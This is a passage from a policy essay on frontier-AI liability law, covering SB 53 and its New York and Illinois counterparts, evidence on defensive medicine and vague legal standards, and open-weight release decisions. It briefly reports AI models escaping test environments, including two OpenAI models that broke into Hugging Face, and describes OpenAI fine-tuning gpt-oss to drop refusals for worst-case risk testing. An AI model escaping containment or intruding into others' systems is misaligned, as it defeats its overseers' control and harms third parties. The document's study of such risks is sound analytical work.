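California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they identify catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use, and how they decide whether to deploy a model. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller developers of frontier models publish a simpler report. The law omits SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

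*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws, since legislators know much less about the risks than the companies do.

A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, which gives it a reason to promise little, as with SB 1047's protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the law sets no particular standard for what the disclosures must contain. A company could therefore write that it will publish a model's weights only if the model scores below a certain level on a test, or describe its decisions in general terms.

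SB 53 clearly applies to open release, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. But it does not require a publisher to monitor downloaded copies, and the framework it requires must cover security only for weights that the publisher has not released. A publisher can learn from SB 53 what it has to disclose and when, but not whether a court would consider the release careful.

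New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares them with California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) details the Illinois law, SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
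| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

The Illinois audits check whether a developer has met the Act's framework requirements, including the requirement to follow the framework it has published. An auditor who found that a developer had skipped a promised fine-tuning test would have to report it, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version of the report. Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Neither the audits nor the faster reporting would settle how much testing is enough.

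New York amended its law considerably after the legislature first passed it in 2025. The original version barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like the ban in SB 1047, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the amended Act shares its core requirements with the California and Illinois laws, and the firm's list of those requirements includes no ban on deployment. This suggests that New York dropped the ban, although the firm does not address the point directly. If the ban survived, publishers would still face a vague unreasonable-risk test in New York that the other two states left out.

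### What SB 53's definitions left out

In July 2026, two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face, exposing a gap in California's SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

The definitions help explain why. SB 53 counts a loss of control, or the theft or alteration of a model's weights, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An intrusion into another company's computers can be alarming without meeting any of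 these tests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025 that legislators had responded to opponents' concerns by narrowing some of the categories to incidents that caused harm.

Wiener told Pho that accepting the narrower law had been a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The company proposed covering conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. According to Mills, Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to recommend new safety plans, which he expected to include wider reporting of loss-of-control incidents.

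Because the wording was specific, OpenAI could tell exactly what it had to report, and this incident was not on the list. A general duty of reasonable care would have covered how the company contained its models, even if nobody had foreseen this kind of escape. But it would not have required a report, and a negligence claim by Hugging Face might have failed if its losses were purely financial. The new proposals would fill this reporting gap, but legislators must keep revising a list of incidents as models acquire new abilities.

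### Federal preemption and ordinary negligence claims

Congress could preempt the state laws, meaning override them with a federal statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), federally licensed organisations would check the developers' compliance twice a year.

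President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a further federal proposal in July 2026, which singled out Colorado's discrimination law even though the state had already repealed it. Mills reported that there was still no federal AI law as of 8 October 2026. The three disclosure laws allow a developer to comply through a federal standard if the state designates it as substantially equivalent, and Illinois also requires the standard to include independent audits.

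A federal ban on state laws that target AI development would not necessarily end negligence suits, because a court could decide that negligence law, which applies to everyone, does not target AI. Congress could, however, write a broader ban that covers tort claims. The state disclosure laws do not shield developers from negligence suits. Illinois bars victims from suing for a violation of SB 315 itself, but someone injured through a published model can still sue its developer for negligence and use the company's safety framework as evidence.

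## Whether uncertain liability makes people overcomply: evidence from medicine, products and experiments

Disclosure laws leave developers unsure how much care a jury will expect. The economic model predicts that moderate uncertainty leads people to take too much care when enforcement is strong, and that weak enforcement leads them to take too little. Economists have tested parts of this prediction on doctors, medical device makers and volunteers in experiments.

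Most of the field studies measure what happens when liability rises or falls. If a state caps damages and doctors then order fewer tests, doctors are evidently responding to the size of the threat. But the cap leaves the definition of careful treatment as vague as before. Testing whether vagueness itself changes behaviour requires comparing people who face the same penalties, enforcement and average standard but differ in how unsure they are about where the standard lies, and few studies come close to doing this.

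### Heart patients and damage caps

Defensive medicine means tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) compared states that had reformed their malpractice laws with states that had not. It used the records of all elderly patients treated for serious heart disease under Medicare, the federal insurance programme, in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Reforms that directly reduced liability, such as caps on damages, lowered medical spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

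*The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of this research, reports that reforms that limited liability only indirectly had no substantial effect on spending. It also reports that the direct reforms had a larger effect on patients with chronic heart disease than on those who had just had a heart attack, probably because doctors have more discretion when an illness is less urgent.

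If the extra treatment did little for patients, doctors were overcomplying. Vague law could have been the cause, but so could a clear standard that was too strict. Doctors also have an unusual reason to overcomply, because an insurer usually pays for an extra scan and the doctor may earn a fee for it. An AI developer pays for its own safety tests, so it has more reason to stop testing when more tests aren't worthwhile. Withholding a model's weights is more like ordering the scan, because outsiders bear much of the loss and the developer may profit.

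Later research has cast doubt on the original estimate. The Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* describes a re-examination of nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. It found no significant fall in hospital spending and somewhat higher spending on doctors' services. One possible reason is that fear of lawsuits makes doctors avoid risky patients and procedures as well as order more tests, so a cap can raise some spending and lower other spending. Van Dijck reviewed the empirical studies, judged the evidence for defensive medicine weak, and thought the problem existed mainly in doctors' minds.

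### Patients who cannot sue

The US military health system allows a sharper comparison. Active-duty patients cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base. Their family members and military retirees can sue, and so can active-duty patients who go to a civilian hospital under contract with the military.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate how doctors behave when they face no liability. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), they had records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 and studied those admitted to hospital. They compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, then used patients who could sue in either place to account for other differences between military and civilian hospitals. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty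 patients had to go to hospitals where they could sue.

Immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by 5%, and both methods gave about the same estimate. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower among patients who could not sue. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients did worse, although the evidence on outcomes is not conclusive, according to the NBER summary. Military doctors are also more likely to be salaried, and active-duty patients are healthier than most.

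This study is better evidence on the effect of more liability than Kessler and McClellan's, because it compares liability with none. The 5% is also a rough upper limit on the effect of vagueness in this setting, since it reflects everything that comes with liability, including damages, the unpleasantness of a lawsuit and doubt about the standard. That limit holds unless a clear duty of care would have made doctors do less than they do under immunity.

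The purely self-interested developer in the worked example would spend nothing on care if it were immune from liability. Military doctors with immunity still provided about 95% as much care as they did without it, presumably because they care about their patients and their professional standing. AI developers have reputations and consciences too, so the worked example probably exaggerates how much their precautions depend on the law. But unlike doctors, developers don't meet the people harmed when their models are misused, so concern for those people may motivate them less.

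### When less liability means more surgery

Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, found that reducing liability can lead to more treatment in childbirth, so fear of lawsuits does not always increase treatment. They used US birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 to compare births in the same counties before and after states changed their tort laws, taking a 10% random sample from states where the law had changed.

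Caps on damages for pain and suffering raised the probability of a caesarean section by about 5% and preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, by 6%. Restricting joint and several liability reduced caesareans by about 7% and preventable complications by 13%. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of several wrongdoers, usually the richest. After the reform, a defendant had to be at least 50% responsible to be made to pay the whole award.

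Currie and MacLeod explain the difference by what doctors would do without legal pressure. A caesarean takes less time than many natural deliveries and earned roughly twice the fee, and American doctors were probably already performing too many. The risk of a lawsuit deterred unnecessary operations, and a cap on damages weakened that deterrent. Restricting joint and several liability tied each defendant's risk more closely to its own conduct, so doctors took more care.

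Several checks support this account. Neither reform affected complications that doctors cannot prevent, such as a breech birth, and new laws had no effect before they came into force. But states often adopted several reforms together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The estimated effect of caps on pain-and-suffering damages depended on whether the analysis included the other reforms. Neither reform measurably changed newborns' health scores.

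Zabinski and Black's *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* also found that certain non-fatal harms to hospital patients became more common after states capped damages. Liability therefore seems both to prevent some careless treatment and to cause some wasteful treatment.

The effect of liability on AI releases should likewise depend on what a developer would do without it. A company that publishes weights to win customers may publish too readily, as some doctors operate too readily, and liability could correct that, whereas a company that prefers to sell access needs little legal pressure to keep its weights private. The childbirth results also count against the Future of Life Institute's proposal to let victims collect full damages from any one of several developers, because a defendant's liability depends less on its own care when it must also pay for others' mistakes.

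Doctors in these studies had insurance that almost always covered the claims against them, and their premiums did not depend on their own claims records. Currie and MacLeod think doctors still fear lawsuits because of the stress, lost time and harm to their reputations. A clear standard would reduce these burdens only if it led to fewer suits or quicker dismissals. For a small AI developer without insurance, the damages themselves could matter much more.

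### From local to national standards

One group of studies examines the content of the legal standard rather than the size of the penalty. Many American states once judged doctors by local customs, then gradually switched to a national standard. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes, Frank and Seabury, 2015) compares surgery rates in each county before and after the switch. County rates moved towards the national rate, and moved further in rural counties.

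Frakes had reported similar results in a 2013 article. He estimated that the switch closed 30% to 50% of the gap between state and national rates for several procedures, with no associated change in patients' health. Doctors apparently knew roughly what the law required and adjusted to it. If they had just practised more defensively whenever the law changed, rates would have risen everywhere instead of converging.

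The switch may also have changed how sure doctors were of their duty. A rural surgeon might find national guidelines easier to look up than the habits of colleagues in nearby towns, or might know those colleagues well and have little idea what surgeons do in Boston. The data do not separate changes in the average standard from changes in doctors' uncertainty about it.

Still, the result is relevant to open releases because it suggests that people respond to whose customs the court will use. If developers behaved like these doctors and courts compared publishers with hosts, as SB 1047 would have allowed, publishers would imitate hosts where they could and might stop publishing where they could not. But courts could examine the customs of thousands of surgeons, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers, and each can influence the custom by which courts will judge it.

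*Physicians' legal defensiveness and knowledge of medical law* compares Danish and American doctors' attitudes to treating terminally ill patients. The Danish doctors surveyed knew the relevant law better and were less defensive. The same researchers had earlier found that American doctors who knew more law were also less defensive. These findings fit the idea that doubt about the law makes people overcomply, but less defensive doctors may find the law easier to learn, and Denmark and the United States differ in many ways besides their doctors' legal knowledge.

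### Suppliers of medical implants

Doctors treat patients repeatedly and seldom stop altogether. The history of medical implants is a closer parallel to the decision to publish model weights, because large companies withheld an input that other innovators needed.

Around 1990, patients whose jaw implants had broken down sued the manufacturer, Vitek. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. DuPont mostly won, but only after years of expensive litigation. Implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, and DuPont and other chemical companies restricted sales of polymers for permanent implants.

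*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compares patenting in implants and other medical devices before and after this increase in suppliers' risk. Implant patenting fell by roughly a third relative to the other devices. Patenting in polymers, a measure of the suppliers' own innovation, did not change significantly. Patents are an imperfect measure of lost benefits, because many never lead to a product and some of the missing implants might have been harmful.

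The polymer suppliers resemble a developer that gives weights away. Both receive little of the value that others create with their product, but victims may sue them for large sums. Both can also stop supplying it without damaging their main business. The chemical companies kept inventing polymers, and a developer that stops publishing weights can keep building models. The people who would have used the polymers or weights bear the loss.

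AI users have better alternatives than the implant makers had. Many can switch to a hosted model or to weights from another publisher, including a foreign one, although researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights themselves. One company's withdrawal would therefore probably do less harm, unless most leading publishers withdrew at once.

Vagueness may have contributed to the suppliers' decision, because DuPont could not be sure every court would excuse a company that had only sold the raw material. But the lawsuits also raised its expected legal costs, which would have been a reason to leave even if it had been certain of winning. Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects most suppliers from such claims. The Act reduced both the liability and the uncertainty about it, so we could not tell from a recovery in supply which had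 mattered more.

### Liability and new products

Implants are an extreme case. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturing firms with different expected liability costs. At low to moderate levels, higher costs went with more innovation, as firms invested in making products safer. At the sample average, liability raised research and development spending relative to firm size by 15%. At very high levels, the effect was negative. Comparisons between firms are weaker evidence than a sudden change in the law, since risky and inventive industries may differ from others in many ways.

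It is hard to know where a frontier AI developer would fall on this curve. A 1-in-1,000 chance of paying $500 million is an expected cost of $500,000, which is small for a company that spends more than $100 million on training a model. The same odds of liability could lead that company to invest in better safeguards but lead a start-up to give up.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, examined lawsuits against leading medical device firms. After a lawsuit, both the defendant and other firms selling the same kind of device introduced fewer new products. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and firms did not patent less. The devices they introduced afterwards seem to have been safer. Some of the missing products may therefore have been the dangerous ones, so a fall in new products after a lawsuit does not prove overdeterrence.

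If AI developers behave similarly, one large judgment over published weights could affect every publisher of comparable models, including those that had been careful.

Reducing liability does not always help inventors either. The Cato Institute's *Tort Reform Innovation* describes research by the same two economists, who found that medical device patenting fell after states limited doctors' liability. Doctors who fear lawsuits are willing to pay for safer equipment, so weaker liability can reduce demand for it. Companies that build on open AI models might likewise pay for better safeguards and testing tools if they expected to be sued themselves.

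### Experiments that vary the standard

Laboratory experiments can change the vagueness of the law while holding everything else constant. In *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016) asked subjects to choose a level of activity under a legal limit that varied more in some treatments than in others. Subjects overcomplied when the limit varied a little, choosing less activity than was socially best, and undercomplied when it varied a lot, choosing more.

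The results follow the same pattern as Raskolnikov's simulations. But he thought vagueness alone would seldom cause undercompliance, whereas Hoeppner and Lyhs found overcompliance only when variability was low. Nobody has measured whether juries in negligence cases are as unpredictable as the experiment's mild treatments or its extreme ones, so the experiment supports the theory but doesn't show whether AI developers would overcomply or undercomply.

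Individual subjects also behaved more erratically when the standard varied at all, and fewer complied as the variation grew. In an industry of thousands of firms, one firm's excess caution might roughly offset another's carelessness. But with only a few frontier developers, a single careless release could cause a disaster that the others' caution would not reverse.

Other experiments suggest that vague rules weaken people's sense of obligation. In studies of 3,226 American online workers, *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) found that ambiguity substantially reduced compliance with a rule. Compliance also fell when people saw somebody else bend or break the rule, but it did not rise when they saw somebody follow it. People disapproved less of rule-bending when the rule was ambiguous. The economic model omits this mechanism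 because it considers only expected costs. If developers respond in the same way, one company that exploits the vagueness of "reasonable care" could make its competitors less careful.

The effect may depend on what people know about others' behaviour. Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, found that rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when subjects had no information about social norms. AI developers know a good deal about each other's practices because the largest publish their safety frameworks.

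A clear expectation can also change behaviour without any penalty. In a negligence experiment reviewed on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, people greatly reduced a risky activity after the experimenters told them what level of it was socially desirable. The reviewer found this puzzling as an account of tort law, because jury instructions never specify how much care is reasonable.

Very large penalties may affect the people who impose them as well as those who face them. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015), a discussion paper on another laboratory experiment, explains that when guilt is uncertain, larger fines can make people less willing to punish. A jury asked to award $500 million against a developer on disputed evidence might hesitate in the same way. Enforcement would then become less likely as the harm grew, which would weaken the incentive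 to guard against catastrophes.

Experiments like these isolate the effect of vagueness better than any study of hospitals, but they usually involve modest sums and quick decisions. A company deciding whether to publish weights has lawyers, months to think and managers who may disagree. Lawyers could make the company more consistent than a laboratory subject, or more cautious if nobody blames them when a useful release doesn't happen.

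### A clear duty and a vague duty in the same law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, contains a rough equivalent of these experiments. It requires companies to disclose certain facts about how they use personal data, and to do so in "clear and plain language". Anyone can check whether a privacy policy includes the required facts, but people can reasonably disagree about whether its language is clear and plain enough.

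Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2023), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, analysed privacy policies that German firms published between 2014 and 2021. Firms disclosed significantly more after the regulation, but their compliance with the vague duty to write readable policies was limited. In a later summary of the research, Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2025) report that policies became less readable on average. Firms complied better with the readability duty in industries that regulators had scrutinised more, or in places where the data regulator had more money.

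This is real-world evidence of undercompliance with a vague duty, and it fits the prediction that the chance of enforcement matters. But the two duties differ in more than vagueness. Including more facts makes a policy longer and harder to read, so obeying the first duty makes the second harder to obey. It is also hard to prove in court that a policy is unreadable, so vagueness and weak enforcement go together here.

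A claim that published weights caused a disaster would receive far more scrutiny than a badly written privacy policy. Developers would also have more to lose, which makes undercompliance less likely if investigators can trace the harm. For minor harms that nobody traces, developers may behave more like the German firms.

### A study that would isolate vagueness

A better test would recruit several hundred lawyers, security specialists and managers who advise software companies on releases. Frontier developers employ too few suitable people, and there are too few of these companies to compare. Each participant would run an imaginary developer, spend part of a budget on care and keep part of the money left after any damages.

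The researchers would randomly assign each participant a range of possible legal standards and a chance of enforcement. The average standard, the harm and the damages would be the same for everyone. With the figures from the worked example, a risk-neutral participant would spend these amounts on care, in millions of dollars:

| Range of possible standards | Certain enforcement (q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 |
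|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 9 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 3.47 |
| 8 to 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 3.47 |
| 5 to 13 | 12.23 | 8.35 | 3.47 |
| 0 to 18 | 9.27 | 6.26 | 3.59 |

Each column shows the effect of vagueness with enforcement held constant. At a 0.5 chance of enforcement, a little vagueness should raise care, but more should reduce it well below the best level of $9 million. At a 0.2 chance, vagueness should make almost no difference, so researchers who tested only weak enforcement might wrongly conclude that vagueness never matters.

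In a second round, participants could choose to publish the model, host it or abandon it. Those who published it could spend at most $9 million on care. Publishing would earn extra money for other participants but very little for the developer. The researchers could count how many worthwhile open releases people gave up because of doubt alone. To see how much doubt ordinary legal language creates, they could give some participants the words "reasonable care" and a few sample verdicts instead of the numerical ranges.

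Researchers could run a field study if a government issued guidance that clarified a duty without making it stricter, more lenient or easier to enforce. They could ask lawyers to predict verdicts before and after the guidance, to check that the predictions became more alike without changing on average. They could then compare companies that the guidance covered with similar companies that it did not. The comparison would be easier in data security, where thousands of firms owe a duty of reasonable care, than among the few developers of frontier models.

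## Whether legal doubt has changed decisions to release AI models

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can compare AI releases before and after it. Indirect evidence comes from developers' stated reasons for their decisions and from the models they have published under ordinary negligence law, but it is hard to interpret. A developer that fears lawsuits may also want to protect its revenue. Publishing a model doesn't show that the developer found the law clear, since it may expect that nobody will manage to sue. A company can also drop a planned release without telling anyone.

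### Meta and the European Union

In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not offer the EU its next multimodal Llama model, which could handle images and other media as well as text. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the company blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". This decision fits the critics' prediction more closely than any other about an open model, but the uncertainty was about a different area of law.

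The dispute was over data protection. European regulators had warned Meta about training models on people's Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta did not know whether it could lawfully use that data. The episode shows that a large developer may abandon a market when it cannot predict what regulators will allow. It reveals little about tort law, because Meta's uncertainty was not about how carefully it had to test a model or whether it would be liable for a criminal's misuse.

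Meta still planned to release the model in the United Kingdom. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* points out that British data protection law is similar, so Meta was probably reacting more to how it expected regulators to apply the law than to the law's wording. That does not prove that uncertainty was the problem, because Meta would also have withheld the model if it had been sure that EU regulators would forbid its training methods.

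Meta also had a reason to complain in public, since the prospect of losing a product puts pressure on regulators. In a later open letter with Ericsson and Spotify, it asked EU leaders to fix what the companies called "inconsistent regulatory decision making" (GZERO Media, *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*). But the complaint was probably more than a bargaining tactic, because Meta resumed training on European data once regulatory conditions changed.

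The EU's AI Act may matter more for Meta's newer models. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in 2026 without deciding whether to publish its weights. If the model poses systemic risk, the Act's open-source exemption does not apply, so Meta would have to meet the Act's basic duties whether or not it published the weights, though keeping them private could make those duties easier to meet.

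### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. American developers already owed reasonable care at the time, but no court had explained what that meant for open weights. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the assumed attacker as a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

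The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for answering unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser. In one set of problems, it had to find mistakes that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they used security puzzles in which it had to break into a system to find hidden text.

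In biology, the altered model beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. The altered model was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 when R1 could browse the web. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm, so comparing them with the altered model probably exaggerates how much danger gpt-oss added.

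OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers treated this comparison as more important than in earlier releases because they could do little to intervene after publishing the weights. The comparison would also help OpenAI dispute causation in court, so one cannot tell from the test results whether safety or legal defence mattered more to the company.

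OpenAI's testing was probably not overcompliance. If it cost $5 million, it would pay for itself by removing a 1-in-20,000 chance of a $100 billion loss, roughly the scale of harm that OpenAI's policy covers, and so would be ordinary care under the Hand formula. The company also tests its hosted models for the same dangers, so it would probably have done much of this work without fear of a lawsuit over open weights.

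OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, but this precaution achieved less. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The reduction therefore did little to lower the model's capability or make it safer. This result does not contradict the evidence for filtering that Bengio and colleagues reported, because removing hazardous material altogether is a stronger measure than halving it.

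The release shows that a large American company may publish weights despite a vague duty of care. But the decision was fairly easy, because the model was no more dangerous than o3 and was unlikely to take many customers from OpenAI's best hosted models. A company would find it harder to justify publishing the weights of a more dangerous or more profitable model.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

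Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before it released the model's weights in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding skills. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts.

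The cut doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure rate on hacking tasks, lowering its success rate from 90.5% to 81%, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) puts the earlier Kimi K3's success rate at 33.3%, so the released model kept more than four fifths of the improvement. It also came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, which suggests that the cut did little harm to ordinary programming.

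Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and the scores are consistent with that aim. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7% of the tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 4.7 points lower than that with the cuts and would have scored 4.8 points higher without them.

It is harder to decide whether the cuts were excessive. Their benefit is limited because an attacker who wants the better hacking model can use DeepSeek's. Some of the harm falls on defenders, who could have used the stronger version to find flaws in their own software. Moonshot argued that open models help organisations secure older systems that get little attention. But if every publisher treated the availability of a rival's model as a reason not to hold back, open models would keep becoming more dangerous. The cuts could therefore be sensible as an industry-wide practice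 even if they were excessive for a single release.

Fear of American tort law is unlikely to explain Moonshot's caution. An American victim who won a lawsuit would probably struggle to collect from a company based in Beijing, and in the economic model, a developer facing so little chance of enforcement takes little care on legal grounds alone. Moonshot had other reasons to be cautious. British and American government testers had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, according to NIST, the US standards institute. Constantin reports that K3 had escaped from a test environment in August, and that the White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

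Chinese policy may also have played a part. On 16 October, a week before Moonshot announced the model, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. The proposal probably came too late to affect the model's training, but officials had raised concerns earlier. In July, Reuters reported talks between the authorities and companies including Alibaba and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

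Moonshot's decision shows that a developer may take burdensome precautions even when it has little fear of being sued. So if an American company removed the same material, that alone would not prove that tort law was the reason.

### The gap between open and closed models

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. For each open model, he counted the days between the release of its weights and the first date a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a common index.

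| Model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 |

As of 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared the length of tasks that models can complete and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in September.

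Chinese developers' open-weight models lead in both ability and use. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture (Lambert, 2026), includes a timeline of key open-weight releases, and nine of the ten since January 2025 are Chinese, the exception being OpenAI's gpt-oss. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026, and that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. American companies still publish weights, including Amazon, OpenAI, Meta, Google (Gemma) and Nvidia (Nemotron).

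Legal doubt could explain part of the Chinese lead, since Chinese companies have less to fear from American courts, but the timing does not fit well. Meta was only 71 days behind the frontier when it published Llama 3.1, while California was still debating SB 1047. Newsom vetoed the bill two months later, yet Chinese models then took the lead. Meta and Amazon released large open models in late 2026, as lawsuits against AI companies were multiplying. If fear of liability had been the main influence, American companies should have published more after the veto and less as the lawsuits grew.

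Revenue is a stronger explanation than legal doubt for why the leading American laboratories keep their best models private. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and describes fears that cheap open models could destroy the profit margins of companies like it. An extra $100 million a year in expected legal costs from publishing weights would be less than 0.2% of that revenue. Such a company would probably keep its best model private even if Congress abolished liability for open releases.

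The licences also suggest that publishers are thinking about money. Lambert notes that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 and Meta's for Muse Spark Open both require companies that sell access to the model to negotiate a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Google, by contrast, has loosened its terms. Its earlier Gemma licences allowed it to restrict use remotely, but Gemma 4 has a standard permissive licence. If Google were becoming more worried about claims over misuse, it would have had some reason to keep that power.

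### Meta changes course

Meta abandoned open release for its leading model in April 2026 and returned to it within months. *Life After Llama* describes the first version of Muse Spark, which Meta kept closed, as a break with the company's Llama strategy and links it to Meta's ambitions for its own products. On 10 August, Meta published a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. It released the weights on 15 October with the announcement *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

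Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, justified the return to openness in an essay. Fortune (2026) reports that he did not want a handful of companies to control powerful AI, and that he presented Meta's open models as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot. In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, the analyst Nick Patience (2026) offers a more commercial explanation, describing the strategy as a way to distribute Meta's AI on hardware that the company does not control.

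Negligence law was as vague in August as it had been in April, so a change in legal doubt is unlikely to explain the reversal. Doubt may have counted against publishing both times, but in August other considerations outweighed it. The company's hesitation over Muse Spark 1.3 shows that it could decide differently about its next model.

### The open-weight letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other organisations published a letter supporting open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic had not signed. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 supporters by 3 August.

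The signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to fund shared datasets and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They accepted that open weights carry real risks. They did not mention liability or ask for a clearer duty of care or protection from lawsuits, although Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which all signed, had objected to the vague standard in SB 1047 in 2024.

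The letter is weak evidence that liability no longer worried its signatories, because it addressed a different threat. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to stop the US government from banning or limiting open models, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. Many of the signatories also use or host open models without training large ones themselves, so they would seldom be the main defendants in a lawsuit over a release.

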